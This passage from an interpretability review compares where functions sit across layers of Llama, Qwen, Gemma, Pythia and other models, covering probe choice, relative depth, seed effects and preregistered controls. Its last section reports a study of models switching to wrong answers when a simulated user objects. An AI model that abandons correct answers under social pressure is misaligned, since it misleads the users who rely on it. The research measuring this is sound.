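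In Qwen2.5 0.5B, the best of 336 heads had an AUROC of 0.742, the same as the 95% threshold from the shuffled labels. An unusually lucky search would therefore find a head about as good by chance, although the same AUROC would look like a useful signal if that head were the only one tested.

The layer where accuracy peaks can also depend on the choice of probe. Balp-Straffon and colleagues trained three linear probes on the same position of Llama 3.1 8B, which has 32 layers. A probe based on the difference between the two average states peaked at layer 14 with an accuracy of 0.81. Logistic regression peaked at layer 20 with 0.92, and a version of the first probe that adjusts for the spread of the states peaked at layer 26 with 0.97. Two papers could therefore report different layers for the same model because they used different probes.

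Selecting layers can also create apparent agreement between model families. *Cross-Family Universality of Behavioral Axes via Anchor-Projected Representations* (2026) compares directions for behaviours in Llama, Qwen, Mistral, Phi and Gemma models. For each model, it tries seven relative depths and keeps the one that makes the directions most similar across families. With five models, there are 16,807 possible combinations of depths. This selection may suit the paper's aim of transferring directions between models, but the similarity at the selected layers overstates how well the families agree at layers chosen in advance.

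### Matching layers by relative depth

Researchers usually compare models of different sizes by relative depth, which is the layer number divided by the total number of layers, so layer 8 of 16 is equivalent to layer 16 of 32. This comparison is fair if a deeper model stretches every step of the computation by the same factor. If combining the words of an instruction takes about four layers in any model, however deep, that step ends at a relative depth of 0.25 in a 16-layer model and 0.08 in a 48-layer model.

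In *Punctuations and Predicates in Language Models*, Chauhan, Chaudhary and colleagues (2026) trained three models to answer questions about short texts, then patched the state at the first full stop with one from another text. If the full stop's state held the content of its sentence, the model should answer as if it had read the other sentence. The effect peaked at layer 4 in both GPT-2 small and a DeepSeek model, which is a third of the way through GPT-2 small's 12 layers but only a sixth of the way through the DeepSeek model's 24. In Gemma, the patch had a negligible effect at every layer.

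"Middle" can also cover a wide range of depths. In the translation experiments by Sia and colleagues, masking the prompt did little harm from a relative depth of about 0.4 to 0.5 in Llama 3.1 8B, 0.63 in StarCoder2 and 0.78 in GPT-Neo. All three could be called "middle", but a developer who used the Llama figure to choose a layer in GPT-Neo would be about ten layers off.

Even training the same design twice can move a component. Trott examined nine versions of each of four small Pythia models, with 14 to 410 million parameters. The nine versions differed in their random seeds but not in their design or training data. He measured how strongly each head attends to the previous token:

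$$R_h = \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{i=2}^{n} A_h(i, i-1)$$

Here $A_h(i,i-1)$ is the weight that head $h$ at position $i$ gives to the token before it. Heads with high values emerged at nearly the same time in every version, after roughly 2 billion tokens of training. The layers where they emerged varied considerably more, between seeds and between sizes. The results on layers also changed when Trott divided a head's attention to the previous token by its attention to its own position.

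A function can also change layers during training. In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) followed heads in Pythia 160M that help to continue a sequence, for example from "11" to "12". Late in training, the main head for this function, in layer 5, stopped performing it, while a head in layer 11 began to perform it more strongly. The model has 12 layers, so a study would have placed the function in the middle or at the end depending on the training stage it examined.

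Trott suggests other ways to compare models, such as by what a component does and how it connects to other components. For instructions, a researcher could test whether the request reaches the answer position before the model looks up the matching content. Two models could share this order even if the steps occur at different relative depths.

### Why the layers may differ

Some models restrict most layers to a window of recent tokens and let only a few layers attend to the whole prompt. Suppose a 30-layer model has a window of 1,000 tokens in every layer except 6, 12, 18, 24 and 30, which have global attention. If the instruction is 4,000 tokens before the answer position, only those five layers can attend to it directly. One of them is in the first third of the network and two are in each of the other thirds, so even if all five give the instruction the same attention, the average is twice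 as high in the middle and late layers as in the early ones. With a prompt of 200 tokens, every layer could attend to the instruction, and this pattern would disappear.

The chat format also affects the path an instruction takes through a model. Gemma 3 27B has no separate role for system prompts, so its template puts their text into the user's turn. Balp-Straffon and colleagues tested how much the system role matters in eight models, using 41 pairs of incompatible instructions, such as answering in JSON and answering in plain prose. They measured how often each model followed the system prompt when the user's message conflicted with it, and how often it followed the first instruction when both were in a single user message. For Gemma 3, the two rates differed by only 0.02.

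Other models reacted differently. Gemma 4 31B obeyed the system prompt 45 percentage points more often than the first instruction in the control, while Llama 3.1 8B obeyed it 29 points less often. All eight models followed the instructions at least 94% of the time when given them separately. Within Gemma 4, the difference rose from −3 points in the smallest model to 19 and then 45 in the larger ones. These results don't show that the models read instructions in different layers, since the same layers could read both instructions and later layers could weigh them differently. But a finding about how one model resolves a conflict may not apply even to another size in its family.

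Further training of a base model also changes its internal states. Bigoulaeva and colleagues report that the two later versions of OLMo-2 tended to have their strongest patches in similar groups of layers, which differed from the base model's, and that these patches were more spread out. *Encoded but Not Decoded* (2026) reports that instruction training lowered the best probe accuracy on a syntax test from 0.812 to 0.625 in Llama 3.2 1B. Results from a base model may therefore be a poor guide to the chat model made from it.

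These causes are hard to separate because models usually differ in several ways at once. In *Encoded but Not Decoded*, probes of Qwen3 and Llama 3.2 recovered more about syntax than the models' answers revealed, but the gap was only 0.042 in Gemma 4 E4B. The paper calls this model an "architectural boundary" rather than a counterexample. Gemma 4 E4B differs from the other two in its attention design, but also in its embeddings and its training on images. Unless researchers state in advance which designs a claim covers, they can explain away any exception as an architectural boundary.

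### What does recur across families

The shared architecture makes some similarities likely. Information about an instruction has to reach a position before later layers can use it there, and the last layers have to prepare a prediction. Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024), in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, found signs of a common order in GPT-2, Pythia and Phi models with up to 6.9 billion parameters. They describe four stages:

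| Stage | What happens | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| First layers | Tokens combine with their neighbours | Heads attend more to the previous five tokens |
| Rest of the first half | Features of the context build up | Probes improve, but the prediction hardly changes |
| Most of the second half | Features turn into a prediction | Neurons that promote particular words become common |
| Last layers | The prediction becomes sharper | Neurons that suppress words outnumber those that promote them |

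An instruction could follow this order, with the request spreading in the first half of the layers and shaping the output in the second, which would agree with the masking results for Llama 3.1 8B. However, Lad and colleagues averaged over a million tokens of ordinary text, not instructions, and they stress that the stages overlap. Some details also varied between model families. Swapping the last two layers ruined Pythia's predictions but left GPT-2's largely intact.

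*Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that signals related to combining rules appear in a restricted middle region of several newer models, including Qwen3 models with 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B. Disturbing components in that region also caused larger changes than disturbing the outer layers. Lad and colleagues, by contrast, found that removing the first layer was catastrophic, while removing a middle layer usually did little harm. The results may differ because the two studies measured different outcomes, since a model can predict ordinary text well without a layer that it needs for a reasoning task.

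The steps of a computation seem to carry over to other models better than the components that perform them. Tigges and colleagues studied how Pythia models complete "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Some heads detect the repeated name, others use this to direct attention away from "John", and a third group copies "Mary" to the end. Once this method had formed during training, it remained stable even as individual heads changed, and they found largely the same method in models from 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters. But the task is simple, all the models come from one family, and the smallest lacked one type of head that the others used.

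*Weight Patching* reports a similar contrast for instructions. In three Llama models, different instructions followed the same general sequence of steps but shared few of their most important heads and neurons. Finding a component in the expected layers also doesn't show that it affects the output. *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico* (2026) looked for neurons tied to particular people and places in Qwen2.5 7B and Qwen3 8B. These neurons were concentrated in the early layers of both models, but the evidence that they affected the output was weaker in Qwen3.

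Chauhan and colleagues found a much sharper difference when they tested whether models depend on punctuation. In one test they set a single layer's states at full stops and question marks to zero, and in another they set all of the layer's other states to zero. Punctuation was both necessary and sufficient for the right answers in 5 of 12 layers of GPT-2, in 1 of 24 layers of the DeepSeek model and in no layer of Gemma. A full stop may therefore be an important relay token in one model but not in another. The cause is unclear, because the three models also differ in size, training data and attention design, and Chauhan and colleagues trained all of GPT-2's weights but made only small additions to the other two.

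### Eight models with the same controls

Aamir and Bin Adil wrote down their hypotheses and thresholds before collecting data and ran the same test on five Qwen2.5 and three Llama models. The models answered factual questions, and a simulated user then objected to the answers. The researchers looked for a direction in the residual stream that separates cases where a model switches to a wrong answer from cases where it keeps the right one. The design would work equally well with instructions in place of objections.

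A positive control used the same method to detect whether the prompt contained an objection at all. It succeeded perfectly in all eight models, so a failure in the main test wasn't due to broken software. A direction needed an AUROC of at least 0.70 to count as usable.

| Model | Best layer | Relative depth | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 3 of 24 | 0.13 | 0.678 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 23 of 28 | 0.82 | 0.632 |
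| Qwen2.5 3B | 33 of 36 | 0.92 | 0.617 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 19 of 28 | 0.68 | 0.778 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 31 of 48 | 0.65 | 0.720 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 13 of 16 | 0.81 | 0.569 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 15 of 28 | 0.54 | 0.655 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 24 of 32 | 0.75 | 0.710 |

In the five models below the threshold, the best layers are scattered across depths from 0.13 to 0.92, as expected if noise largely determines the peak. In the three models above it, they lie between 0.65 and 0.75. Three random depths would be this close together only about 3% of the time. This hints that a strong signal appears at a similar depth across models, but two of the three belong to one family.

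In the causal test, removing the direction from every layer of Qwen2.5 7B reduced switches to wrong answers by 4.8 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.2 to 8.3). In Llama 3.1 8B, the same procedure raised them by 1.4 points (95% confidence interval from a reduction of 2.0 to an increase of 4.8). The effect in Qwen therefore did not carry over to Llama, even though both models had passed the threshold.

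As a negative control, Aamir and Bin Adil removed the direction that had failed the threshold in Qwen2.5 1.5B. Switches fell by 2.1 points, with an interval from −5.9 to +2.1. They conclude that removing this direction does nothing, but the interval includes a reduction as large as the one in the 7B model. The control is consistent with their claim that only strong directions matter, but can't establish it. A larger sample, or several random directions in the 7B model, would be a stronger test.

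The first layer provided another check. Its heads have combined the tokens only once, so Aamir and Bin Adil argue that these heads can't yet show whether the model will give in. In Qwen2.5 7B, however, 57% of them exceeded their own chance threshold, compared with 25% in the middle third. Some were probably detecting the wording, because the researchers had always compared cases with differently worded objections. Studies of instructions could use the first layer in the same way to see how much of a signal comes from the words of the prompt.

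Aamir and Bin Adil also identified five sources of error:

- **Numerical precision:** Switching from 32-bit to 16-bit arithmetic changed between 10% and 12% of the outcome labels. If researchers use lower precision only for their largest models, they could mistake this change for an effect of size.
- **Definition of failure:** In Qwen2.5 1.5B, emotional objections seemed less harmful than plain ones when only wrong answers counted as failures. They seemed more harmful when withdrawn answers counted too, although that second difference wasn't statistically significant.
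- **Wording:** One set of objections led models to withdraw their answers in 0.9% of cases, while three rewordings led to 25% to 30%. Many of these replies disputed the objection itself, for example by pointing out that a model has no friends.
- **Software:** The program for interventions made Llama 3.1 8B repeat itself in 13% of cases, compared with less than 1% in the program for ordinary text generation. Qwen2.5 7B had no such problem.
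- **Chance thresholds:** A formula that worked for about 30 layers was too strict for hundreds of heads. It rejected the best head in Qwen2.5 7B, which had passed the correction for searching many heads.

The software problem affected the Llama test equally with and without the direction, so it doesn't explain why removing the direction had no effect. But it made the Llama model behave differently in the causal test than in the ordinary runs. A researcher who repeats a layer experiment in a second model family should therefore first check that the unmodified model gives the same answers in both programs.
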